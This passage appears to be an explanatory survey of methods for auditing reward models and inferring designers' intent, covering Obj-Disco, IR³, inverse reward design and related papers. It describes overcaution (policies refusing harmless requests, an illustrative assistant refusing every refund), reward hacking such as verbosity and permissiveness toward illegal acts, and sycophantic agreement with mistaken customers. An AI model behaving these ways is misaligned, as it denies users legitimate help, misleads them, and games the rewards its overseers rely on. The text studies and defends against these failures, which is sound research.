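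Obj-Disco then looks for the suggested objective that best explains the reward. It fits the weights by linear regression on the earlier checkpoints, measures the error on the last one, and provisionally selects the objective that reduces the error most. The residual is the part of the reward that the weighted sum still fails to explain. For the next round, Obj-Disco draws 100 prompts at random, keeps the 25 with the largest residuals, and gives the proposer the responses to those. The search is greedy, meaning it makes the best single addition each time and never reconsiders an earlier choice, although it does refit the weights.

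To illustrate with the support assistant, suppose the older project had supplied a reward model that returned the same totals as the three-term formula. For the mistaken customer who wants a refund, a reviewer would see only the totals for the four responses: 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.8. If the search has already found "fix the customer's problem", with a weight of 1.0, that objective accounts for 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0 of these totals, respectively, leaving residuals of 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The residuals are largest where the assistant agrees with the customer, so the proposer might suggest agreement next. Giving agreement a weight of 0.5 would leave a residual of 0.3 for each response that grants a refund and 0 for the others.

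Every selected objective must pass two tests before it joins the list. The first checks that the description is clear enough for others to apply. Two language models score 50 responses using only the description, and their average must stay within 0.15 of the original scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second checks that the policy's average score on the objective follows a predictable trend over the checkpoints, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. It allows a mean squared error of up to 0.12, which is a typical miss of about 0.35 on the same scale, so it probably rejects very little.

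Chen and colleagues judged the finished list by training a new policy on it and comparing the results:

Model-Fit = (original reward earned by the policy trained on the list) / (original reward earned by the policy trained on the original reward)

Obj-Disco consistently scored above 90% on Model-Fit, both in tests with three known objectives of equal weight and in tests with existing reward models. The paper summarises this as capturing more than 90% of "reward behavior", which could be mistaken for explaining 90% of the variation in the reward. Model-Fit is a ratio of two average rewards. It doesn't subtract the policy's reward before training, so a policy that started with a high reward could score well after learning little. Asking a language model to list all the objectives in one attempt sometimes produced a score close to Obj-Disco's, but the scores varied more between runs.

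The most relevant experiment for unreviewed terms used an open-source reward model intended to promote helpfulness. The researchers trained a policy on it with conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data, then ran Obj-Disco 34 times. An AI judge, which had instructions to flag only clear cases, found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of the runs. One list gave these weights:

- Enhance specificity and clarity in practical advice responses: 0.35
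- Increase response length and verbosity: 0.27
- Increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts: 0.08

The reward model's developers presumably wanted the advice, may have tolerated the length, and would have rejected the permissiveness. Asking for the whole list in one attempt never produced a misaligned objective. Choosing prompts at random rather than by their residuals reduced the rate to 32.4%. A fixed set of 15 objectives that the researchers wrote in advance reached 44.1%, which was not statistically significantly different from Obj-Disco's rate. A team with a good checklist may therefore do nearly as well as Obj-Disco.

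A single run missed the problem about two times in five. If runs are independent, at least one of three would find it about 93% of the time. Runs also produce different lists, which can suggest opposite conclusions. Another run on the same reward model listed "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03. A reviewer who saw only that line would have been reassured, though the same list also included an increase in biased language.

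Chen and colleagues also used Obj-Disco to compare two reward models from the Skywork family. The larger one produced a policy that refused unethical requests, while the smaller one produced a policy that hedged and added disclaimers. Developers choosing between them on benchmark scores would not have seen this difference. In another experiment, the researchers replaced a harmful objective that Obj-Disco had listed with its opposite and retrained the policy. Ten further runs of Obj-Disco found nothing misaligned. Ten misses in a row would be very unlikely at the original detection rate, so the policy had probably changed. However, this check was not independent, because the repair was also based on Obj-Disco's output.

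Tests with people gave weaker support. Participants who saw example responses that Obj-Disco had chosen to illustrate an objective picked the right description from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When people and the AI judge scored responses on the same objectives, their scores correlated at 0.497. In a third study, participants saw a response from the original trained policy and chose the most similar of four other responses. They chose the one from the policy trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6% of the time, more often than any alternative.

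### IR³: reconstructing the reward from behaviour

Obj-Disco needs the reward model's scores. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover a reward without them by comparing a policy before and after training.

They rely on a formula for what reinforcement learning does when it includes a penalty for drifting from the starting policy:

P_after(response) = P_before(response) × exp(R / β) / Z

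R is the response's reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a per-prompt constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Responses with higher rewards become more likely, so a change in probability is evidence about the reward. With β set to 1, a response that became twice as likely must have a reward about 0.69 higher than one whose probability stayed the same, because exp(0.69) ≈ 2. The formula describes training that has fully converged, which real training only approximates.

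Nobody can calculate Z directly, because it involves every possible response. IR³ avoids the calculation by training a new network to tell the trained policy's responses from the original policy's. For each prompt, the network scores one response from the trained policy and four from the original policy, and learns to give the trained policy's response the highest score. Z is the same for all five responses, so it cancels out. After 50,000 such comparisons, the network's scores serve as the reconstructed reward. They can rank responses to the same prompt but not responses to different prompts, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt would not change which response the network picks.

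To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained policies on five known reward models and compared each reconstructed reward with the original. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but its results contradict this. They then trained new policies on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new policy's responses to the original's in 45.8% to 49.2% of cases, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

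A reconstructed reward is still a network that nobody can read, so IR³ breaks it into features. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal activity as a few active features from a large set. The last step of the reward network is a simple weighted sum, which lets IR³ write the score as a weighted sum of features:

R ≈ ω1·f1 + ω2·f2 + ... + constant

Each f measures how active a feature is in a given response, and each ω is a fixed weight. This has the same form as a written reward with several terms, except that the features have no names yet.

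To decide which features to blame, IR³ needs examples of responses that people already know to be reward hacking. For each feature it calculates:

z = (average contribution in hacked examples − average contribution overall) / standard deviation overall

IR³ flags a feature if z is above 2 and the feature adds to the reward in the hacked examples. Subtracting the overall average keeps the method from flagging features that contribute to every good answer. GPT-4o then names each flagged feature based on the 100 passages that activate it most. In an experiment on length bias, IR³ flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In an experiment on excessive caution, it flagged 19, covering refusals, hedging and safety phrases.

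The rule can also miss a harmful feature that is active nearly all the time. In the support illustration, agreement contributes either 0 or 0.5 to the reward, and it averaged 0.45 over the logged conversations. The assistant therefore agreed 90% of the time, and the standard deviation is 0.15. Suppose a reviewer collects examples in which the assistant agrees with mistaken customers, so agreement contributes 0.5 in every one. Then z = (0.5 − 0.45)/0.15, or about 0.33, and the rule would not flag the agreement term even though every example shows the harm it does.

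Once IR³ has flagged some features, it splits the reconstructed reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and offers four ways to repair the policy. Clean training retrains the policy on the clean part alone. Penalty training also subtracts a penalty for the hacking part. Capped training maximises the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a limit, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. In distillation, the policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and learns to imitate the one that IR³ scores highest after the penalty, which avoids further reinforcement learning.

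Beigi and colleagues tested the repairs in three experiments. The first two columns below come from a test where the researchers knew the true reward, the next two from the test of length bias, and the last two from the test of excessive caution.

| | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Rate of longer but worse answers | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests | Refusals of harmful requests |
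|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Clean training | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalty training | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Capped training | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Penalty training reduced the gap between the proxy and the true reward by 78%. InfoRM, the best of the established methods, reduced the gap to 1.08 and the refusal rate on harmless requests to 14.5%. Distillation was weaker on most measures, but it had the highest win rate and took 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

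These results cover well-known kinds of hacking for which examples already existed. Penalising a feature is also risky when the feature is sometimes useful. The flagged groups include caveats and hedging, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models already favour confident wrong answers over hedged ones. A repair that subtracts more points for hedging could strengthen that preference. The experiments measured refusals, but not whether the repaired policy still expressed doubt when doubt was warranted.

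### What the two methods need and what they miss

Obj-Disco suits a developer auditing its own training, because it requires the saved checkpoints and a reward score for every response, and outsiders rarely have either. IR³ can reconstruct a reward from only the responses of the original and trained policies, so an outside auditor could use it on any model with both versions available. To flag anything, the auditor would also need roughly 100 to 500 known examples of hacking, and to repair the policy, the ability to retrain it. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known examples limits the method for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. OpenAI could have used IR³ to study goblins after the safety researcher noticed them, but probably couldn't have used it to find them in the first place.

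A team with full access might run Obj-Disco first, collect examples of any harmful objective it suggests, and use them in IR³. Neither paper tests this combination.

Obj-Disco is likely to overlook rare behaviour. It ranks prompts by average error and selects the objective that most reduces overall error, so it can easily choose another variant of "be more detailed" over a term that affects one response in a thousand. IR³ can only detect changes between the two policies, so it can miss behaviour already present in the starting policy. By the time of GPT-5.5, goblins were in the supervised fine-tuning data. If an auditor used the fine-tuned model as the starting point, both policies would mention goblins, and the reconstruction would attribute only any later increase to the reward.

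Neither method can find a term that had no effect during training. The refund term in the support illustration, for example, left no residual for Obj-Disco to explain and no change in behaviour for IR³ to detect.

A list of objectives can fit the reward closely and still name the wrong ones. Two objectives that always occur together in the data fit equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as the proposer's wording. In the support assistant's training conversations, the customer's diagnosis was always correct, so an objective called "confirm correct diagnoses" would get exactly the same scores as "agree with whatever the customer says", and a weight of 0.5 would fit either one perfectly. The designers would probably keep a term with the first name and delete one with the second. Retraining a policy on the list, as both papers do, would not show which name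 was right if the new policy were run only on the same conversations, because many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where they predict different scores, such as a reply that agrees with a mistaken customer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a search that includes this kind of check. The search generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then filtered them with counterfactual tests, which alter a response to see whether the score changes as the explanation predicts. Six explanations remained, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from such explanations improved their results on two bias benchmarks, which suggests that at least some of the explanations were right.

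## What the written reward says about intent

A complete list of terms and weights describes what training will reward, which may differ from what the designers wanted. Inverse reward design is a method for inferring what they wanted from the reward they wrote. It compares how likely they would have been to write that reward under different possible intentions.

That likelihood depends on where the designers tried out the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, and assume nothing about how well those rewards work elsewhere. Alice's test routes had no lava, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same driving there as the one she wrote. Her reward is therefore no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

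*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. Alice builds an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She starts with a penalty for price alone, sees the assistant choose a $6 flight with a stop over a $7 nonstop one, and adds a penalty of 5 for each stop. The assistant now picks the right flight, so she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one in training, and it later buys one because it is cheaper. Someone reading her reward could infer only that the nonstop flight was the best of those on offer, not whether she would pay more to fly by day.

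### From a written weight to a probability

In its simplest form, the assumption about designers is:

P(proxy | intended) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average value, by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the proxy reward produces in the training environment. The number β sets how reliably the designers pick good rewards. If β is 0, they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always write the reward with the highest V. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

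P(intended | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | intended) × P(intended)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of each candidate intention before anyone looks at the written reward. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability afterwards.

The support assistant's agreement term illustrates the arithmetic, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the customer's diagnosis is always correct in the training conversations, and that the assistant can choose between two replies. Both fix the problem, but one also confirms the diagnosis. Both earn the same for "solved", so that term doesn't affect the choice. Suppose also that β is 2, and that the agreement weight the designers want and the one they write can each be −0.5, 0 or +0.5. An assistant trained with +0.5 always confirms the diagnosis, one trained with −0.5 never does, and one trained with 0 does so half the time.

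If the designers want a weight of +0.5, the behaviour that results from writing −0.5, 0 or +0.5 is worth 0, 0.25 or 0.5 to them. Multiplying these values by β and taking exponentials gives 1, 1.649 and 2.718, which add up to 5.367. The probability that they write +0.5 is therefore 2.718/5.367, or 0.506. The table shows the same calculation for the other two intentions, with a prior of one third on each of the three.

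| Intended weight | exp(β × V) if they write −0.5 | If they write 0 | If they write +0.5 | Total | Probability of writing +0.5 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 1.974 | 0.186 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.32 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.649 | 2.718 | 5.367 | 0.506 | 0.49 |

Finding +0.5 in the file raises the probability that the designers wanted +0.5 from 0.33 to 0.49. The gain is modest partly because designers with a β of 2 often misjudge differences of half a point. Even with perfect designers, as β grows without limit, the probability would approach only 0.75. The other 0.25 is the probability that the designers don't care about agreement, since such designers would still write +0.5 a third of the time.

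### The normalising constant

The "Total" column holds the normalising constant, which turns the exponentials into probabilities. A reviewer can't leave it out because it differs between intentions. Without it, the posterior in the example would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, which greatly overstates the evidence. An intention under which many behaviours have high value would get credit for all of them, even though the designers could have produced most of them by writing a different reward function.

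In a real project, the total covers every reward that the designers might have written, and calculating it requires knowing what behaviour each reward would produce. Three terms with three possible weights each make 27 rewards, and so 27 training runs. If the weights can take any value, the number of rewards is infinite. Mindermann and colleagues reduce the computation by working out the behaviour for each written reward once and reusing it for every candidate intention, but they still have to do this for every written reward.

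Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first draws a limited sample of possible rewards, finds the behaviour that each would produce, and adds up the exponentials for those alone. They found that it helped to include the candidate intention itself among the sampled rewards. (The printed formula lacks the exponential on that extra entry, apparently through a misprint, which matters to anyone who copies it into code.)

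The second approximation replaces the total over rewards with a total over behaviours. It comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward by watching somebody perform a task. The reviewer finds the behaviour that the written reward produces in training and then pretends that an expert demonstrated it β times. The more skilled the designers, the more demonstrations the reviewer imagines. For the agreement weight, this gives

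posterior ∝ exp(2w) / (1 + exp(w))²

where w is the intended weight and the two parts of the bottom line stand for the two possible replies. The result is 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, almost the same as the exact answer. The example is too small to show how well the approximation works in general, but it shows why it is reasonable. What the written reward contributes to the inference is a statement about which behaviour is good in the training environment.

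### Planning when the reward is uncertain

A posterior is only useful if it changes what the system does. The obvious plan is to maximise the average reward over all the candidate intentions, but this amounts to using one reward with the average weights, and it throws the uncertainty away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. They draw a set of possible weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest score is highest:

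best route = the route that maximises (the minimum, over the sampled weights, of its reward)

The planner can take the minimum reward over the sampled weights either for the whole route, using one set of weights throughout, or for each step separately. The second method is more pessimistic, since different weights can count against different steps, but it worked much better in tests. *Inverse Reward Design* suggests that this is because the sample is small. When each step has its own minimum, a single sampled reward that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot off it, whereas a minimum for the whole route needs a single sampled reward to be the worst case for every kind of terrain at once.

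Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary but can determine which action the planner picks. If a designer happens to give one of two actions a value of zero on every feature, that action scores 0 under every candidate reward, and the planner will choose it unless the other action scores above 0 under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried measuring rewards relative to the starting position, to the robot's average behaviour in training, and to a summary of all the available routes. The training average worked best, probably because the training and test maps were alike, and the researchers expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

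### Lavaland

They tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid in which a robot moves towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The intended reward penalised lava, but the proxy's designer, like Alice, had never thought of it. They then measured the proportion of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the first of the experiment's four versions, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava. Any weight on the lava indicator would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the inference left that weight uncertain. In the second, two sensors each reported the terrain and always agreed during training. At test time, one sensor reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. This imitates reward hacking, where two measures that are correlated in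 training later stop being correlated.

The other two versions replaced the indicators with 50 numerical readings for each cell. The readings' typical values depended on the terrain, and the reward had no term for lava. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, the researchers sampled 1,000 examples of the three safe terrains and fitted a linear formula that predicted the value from the readings. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

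A robot that optimized the proxy reward as written entered lava more often than one that combined inverse reward design with cautious planning. The combined method worked about as well on the 50 raw readings as on the clean indicators. The classifier version was harder for every approach because the classifier had to assign lava to one of its existing categories and sometimes labeled it as the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the rates but don't state them in the text, so they are best used to compare methods.

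In the first two versions of Lavaland, the researchers picked the proxy reward at random, and in the other two they set its values themselves. The experiments show that a robot can avoid unfamiliar terrain if it accounts for what its training left undecided, but because the proxies were chosen this way, they do not test whether real designers choose rewards as the formula assumes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several limits of their method. Cautious planning avoids every unfamiliar thing, so a robot that steers round lava would also steer round an unexpected pot of gold. The inference has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is slow in a complicated environment. It can find the intended reward only if something close to it is among the candidates, which were all weighted sums of the available features. If those features were the red, green and blue values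 of each cell's colour, for example, there might be no weighted sum that expressed what Alice wanted. Their model of designers' mistakes is also simple and doesn't allow for errors biased in one direction.

The reference point would matter a great deal for the support assistant. Suppose the agreement term's weight could still be −0.5, 0 or +0.5, and ignore the other terms. If the reference is no agreement, agreeing could lower the reward by 0.5 and withholding agreement could not lower it at all, so a cautious assistant would not agree. But the assistant agreed in 90% of the logged training conversations. Measured against that average, agreeing is a departure of 0.1 and could lower the reward by at most 0.05, while withholding agreement is a departure of 0.9 and could lower it by 0.45. The cautious assistant would then agree with everyone, including mistaken customers. For refunds, if the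 possible weights are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, both reference points lead to zero refunds, and the assistant would refuse every request, even when the company owed the money.

### When nobody chose the weight

The formula assumes that the designers chose every weight for the behaviour it produced. An unreviewed weight breaks this assumption. The support team copied 0.5 from an old file, so the weight would have been 0.5 whether the team wanted agreement, disliked it or had no opinion. Treating the number as a deliberate choice attributes to the team an intention it may never have had.

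A reviewer can allow for this by adding the possibility of copying to the calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method doesn't include this step, which serves here only as an illustration. Suppose the reviewer has traced the agreement term to the older project but can't rule out that somebody on the new team considered the number. The reviewer puts the chance that the team simply inherited it at 80%, and treats an inherited weight as equally likely to be −0.5, 0 or +0.5 whatever the team wants. Then:

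P(+0.5 | intended) = 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × (probability from the original formula)

| Intended weight | Original likelihood | Original posterior | Likelihood with an 80% chance of copying | Posterior with an 80% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.186 | 0.18 | 0.304 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.32 | 0.333 | 0.33 |
| +0.5 | 0.506 | 0.49 | 0.368 | 0.37 |

The posterior is now almost the same as the prior. Assuming that the designers are extremely skilled barely changes it, because their skill only affects the weights they chose. With an infinite β and the same 80% chance of copying, the posterior probabilities are 0.25, 0.31 and 0.44. If the reviewer is certain that the team copied the weight without considering it, the posterior equals the prior exactly.

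A separate probability of copying for each term lets the reviewer trust one weight and discount another, which is why it helps to have traced where each came from. Lowering β would also account for careless designers, but β applies to the whole reward, so a lower value would weaken the evidence from the "solved" weight too, even though the team discussed and approved that term.

The 80% calculation may slightly understate what a copied weight can reveal. The team did test the assistant, and a team that disliked agreement might have noticed it and removed the term. If this would have happened half the time, and the team would otherwise have left a copied weight alone, the posterior becomes 0.20, 0.38 and 0.42. The term's survival is mainly evidence against the team having disliked agreement, and doesn't distinguish well between a team that wanted agreement and one that didn't care.

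For the refund weight, both versions of the calculation give the same answer. No training conversation involved a refund, so V is the same for every possible written weight. Whatever the designers intended, they would therefore write each of the three weights with probability one third. Averaging one third with one third still gives one third, so the posterior equals the prior. This would be true even if the designers had debated the refund weight for a week and the project's notes might show it, because the calculation only uses behaviour in training.

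The agreement term has a similar gap, because the training conversations don't distinguish confirming correct diagnoses from agreeing with everyone. If the candidates have a single weight for all agreement, the 0.49 in the original posterior also applies to agreeing with mistaken customers, but if they have a separate weight for that, its posterior stays at one third for each value. Separating the weights also stops the cautious assistant from agreeing with everyone. The training average for agreeing with mistaken customers is 0, so the planner now treats such agreement as unfamiliar and avoids it.

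Reviewers should therefore put more effort into choosing the candidates than into refining β. They can often find a missing distinction by asking which situations the test conversations left out.

### Mistaking what the designers could have chosen

The closest published analysis of unchosen weights, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), is about people who never saw their alternatives. In one example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice a cheaper and larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes they compared both will conclude that they like flashy packets, high prices and fewer peanuts.

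Freedman and colleagues use a formula like the one in inverse reward design. It calculates the probability of a choice by dividing a term for the chosen option by the sum of the terms for all the options the person could have chosen. If there was only one option, the probability is 1 whatever the person wanted, so the choice carries no information. The same is true of a weight that a team copied without considering any other number.

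One study tested the effect of wrong assumptions about a person's options in small simulated grids, using demonstrated routes as the evidence. It did not test written rewards, but mentions them as another kind of evidence with the same problem. The study measured regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the one a robot with the right set of options would have made. Some mistakes made little difference on average. In the worst of the five types, the person had never considered the best route, and their options included some the robot didn't know about. Average regret for that type was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for each of the other four.

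That type was so harmful because the route the person offered could be the worst of those the robot believed they had considered. The robot then concluded that they wanted roughly the opposite of what they did want. A copied weight can have the same effect. If the support team wanted a weight of −0.5, the +0.5 in the file is the worst of the three. The original calculation lowers the probability of their intention from 0.33 to 0.18, while the version that allows for copying lowers it only to 0.30.

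### Other models of designers' mistakes

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, consider a designer whose reward weights may each be corrupt, independently of the others. They assume two versions of the reward from different sources. If few weights are corrupt, one version is probably right wherever the two differ, so every combination of their weights should remain a candidate. For the support assistant, a reviewer might compare the copied reward, whose weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3, to one written from the project brief, whose weights are 1.0, 0 and 0. This leaves four candidates, because each of the two copied terms can be included or left out.

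Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn against multiplying the evidence from two sources that conflict. Each source may make every candidate look very unlikely, and normalising the product can then give a meaningless result. They prefer to use a wider spread of candidates. However, their approach produces more confident conclusions where the sources agree, and it depends on the sources being corrupted independently. Two reward files derived from the same old project will agree on the copied weights, but this agreement is no evidence that anyone wanted those weights.

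Designers may also be wrong about the world instead of the reward. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. Any reward that makes the robot reach the safe state will look wrong to the supervisor, and any reward that looks right will lead to the unsafe one. They conclude that no single "true" reward exists here for a method to recover. An expectation, such as ending up safe, does carry over from the supervisor's picture of the world to the real one. The support designers made this kind of mistake if they believed that customers would always be right. Their expectation that problems get fixed still applies, though the weights they chose may be wrong.

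In Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the robot works out which states the supervisor must have expected it to reach or avoid, then asks about the ones that affect the plan. In simulated grids, a modified version of inverse reward design produced plans that violated the supervisor's expectations in almost every case, averaging 0.9 to 6 violations depending on the task. The modified version skipped the posterior and gave positive rewards to possible goals and negative rewards to possible dangers, so this isn't a fair test of the original method. Mechergui and Sreedharan also assume that the robot knows what the supervisor believes, and they leave out errors made while writing the reward down, such as bugs in its code.

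Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that inverse reward design needs a written reward that already produces near-optimal behaviour, and that the ones in their own tests don't. They assume that most mistakes give too much reward to bad behaviour. They keep the written reward and learn a correction to it from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours. Where the written reward ranks a pair the wrong way round, their method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits the support assistant, whose copied terms can only add points. The method relaxes the assumption as training goes on, in case the written reward's mistakes give too little reward to good behaviour.

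Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, bring cautious planning up to date without modelling the designers at all. They suppose only that the intended reward has a correlation of r with the proxy over the behaviour of some reference policy, and train against the worst reward that fits. After rescaling the proxy to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, the policy maximises:

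r × E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy's. If r is 1, the second part disappears and the policy maximises only the proxy. As r falls, the penalty for departing from the reference grows. In five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalises such departures but relies on a fixed proxy. A version for rewards that are weighted sums of features also reports the weights of the worst-case reward, which could show a reviewer which features leave the policy most vulnerable.

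The correlation depends on the data used to calculate it, so it can mislead. In the support illustration, if fixing the problem and agreeing with the customer were independent in the 1,000 logged conversations, the copied reward would have a correlation of 0.94 with "solved" alone. A reviewer could reasonably take this as a sign that the reward was nearly right, but the figure describes only conversations in which the customer was right.

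### Language models

As of October 2026, little published work appears to apply inverse reward design to the training rewards of language models. The nearest attempt, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), treats language itself as the written reward. It simulates an expert who helps a beginner gather mushrooms. The expert can name a mushroom to pick or describe what makes mushrooms good, for example by saying how much a blue one is worth. An expert who considers only the current patch tends to name a mushroom or give exaggerated descriptions, while one who considers many future patches prefers accurate descriptions.

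A beginner who wrongly assumed that the expert was thinking ahead drew conclusions that were too general, and did worse than one who took the words literally. The solution was to treat the expert's foresight as unknown and sum over the possibilities. The calculation for a copied weight likewise sums over whether or not somebody chose the weight. Sumers and colleagues used simulated speakers and no large language models, so their results don't show how well the approach would work on a real system's instructions.

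Two more recent papers address parts of the problem. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) likens a user's prompt to a proxy reward because the prompt omits some of the user's requirements and the alternatives they had already rejected. An agent can therefore follow the prompt exactly and still defeat its purpose. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that the right reward can sometimes be inferred from the feedback of evaluators who misunderstand what an AI system did, provided that their beliefs are known. Both papers concern what people say about a system's work, and neither covers a weight that nobody chose.

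One likely reason for the gap is compute, since every alternative reward in the normalising constant could require another training run. A team could use less compute by saving several responses to each training prompt, scoring them under each alternative reward, and treating the highest-scoring response as a rough guide to what training on that reward would produce. None of these papers tests this shortcut, and it would miss behaviour that only appears after long training, because no saved response would contain it.

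## Evidence beyond the written reward: questions, examples and records

A reviewer who has read the written reward is still almost as uncertain as before about what the support designers wanted. In the illustration, after allowing for an 80% chance of copying, the probabilities that they wanted an agreement weight of −0.5, 0 or +0.5 are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, and each possible refund weight still has a probability of one third. The reviewer could try to learn more by watching what the designers do, such as which replies they praise and which faults they hurry to fix. But watching cannot resolve some doubts about what people want, however long it continues.

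### Goals and mistakes look alike

Different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Sometimes this is harmless, as when doubling every weight leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Other ambiguities shrink when the observer sees people pursue the same goal under different conditions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers experts who share a reward but act in environments with different dynamics or discount factors. Comparing two or three such experts can narrow down the reward, although one degree of freedom always remains.

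That analysis assumes that the experts act optimally apart from some randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know how rational a person is. They describe the person as a reward plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Even if the observer knows exactly how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward fits, because some planner would turn it into the observed behaviour. An observer who maximises a reward that fits can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

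When several explanations fit a person's behaviour, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and the planner, and find that several absurd explanations are about as short as any can be. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they are doing at each moment and never make a mistake. A third is that they want the opposite and always fail. Adding a few lines of code to the shortest program that generates the behaviour is enough to produce any of these. No explanation can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward also generates the behaviour.

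A sensible explanation also has to include which actions were mistakes and how large the mistakes were. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would include many such details. Reversing both the reward and the planner in that account would produce another of almost the same length, which predicts the same behaviour from the opposite goals.

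The argument has two weak points. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a language in which operations such as reversing a reward take little code. They also argue, but don't prove, that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour happened to compute it from their actual goals and biases, the sensible explanation would be about as short as its rivals, but it still wouldn't be clearly shorter than the version that reverses the reward and predicts the same behaviour.

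The formula in the previous section has the same ambiguity on a small scale. It depends on β multiplied by the value of the behaviour, so reversing the signs of both leaves the probability unchanged. Designers with a β of 2 who want agreement write +0.5 with probability 0.506, and so do designers with a β of −2 who want to discourage it. No reward file could prove that β is positive, but a reviewer assumes so because people usually try to get what they want.

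Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of belief a normative assumption, and they are fairly hopeful that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, could settle the rest. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann leave open which assumptions would be enough in general, but modest ones can help a lot in reviewing a single reward. For the support assistant, the reviewer might assume that the designers want customers' problems fixed, that they choose what they prefer more often than not, and that they meant what they wrote in the project brief. It helps to write these assumptions down so that others can dispute them.

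### How wrong the model of a person can be

An observer who gets the sign of β right may still describe the person slightly wrongly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much such errors can distort the inferred reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Their results assume finitely many states and actions and concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

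The guarantees are poor. With the standard models, an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about what each action leads to, can't guarantee an error below 0.5. For the discount factor, this is because some additions to a reward cancel out exactly at one factor and so don't affect behaviour. At any other factor they leave a remainder, which can be arbitrarily large because the additions can be.

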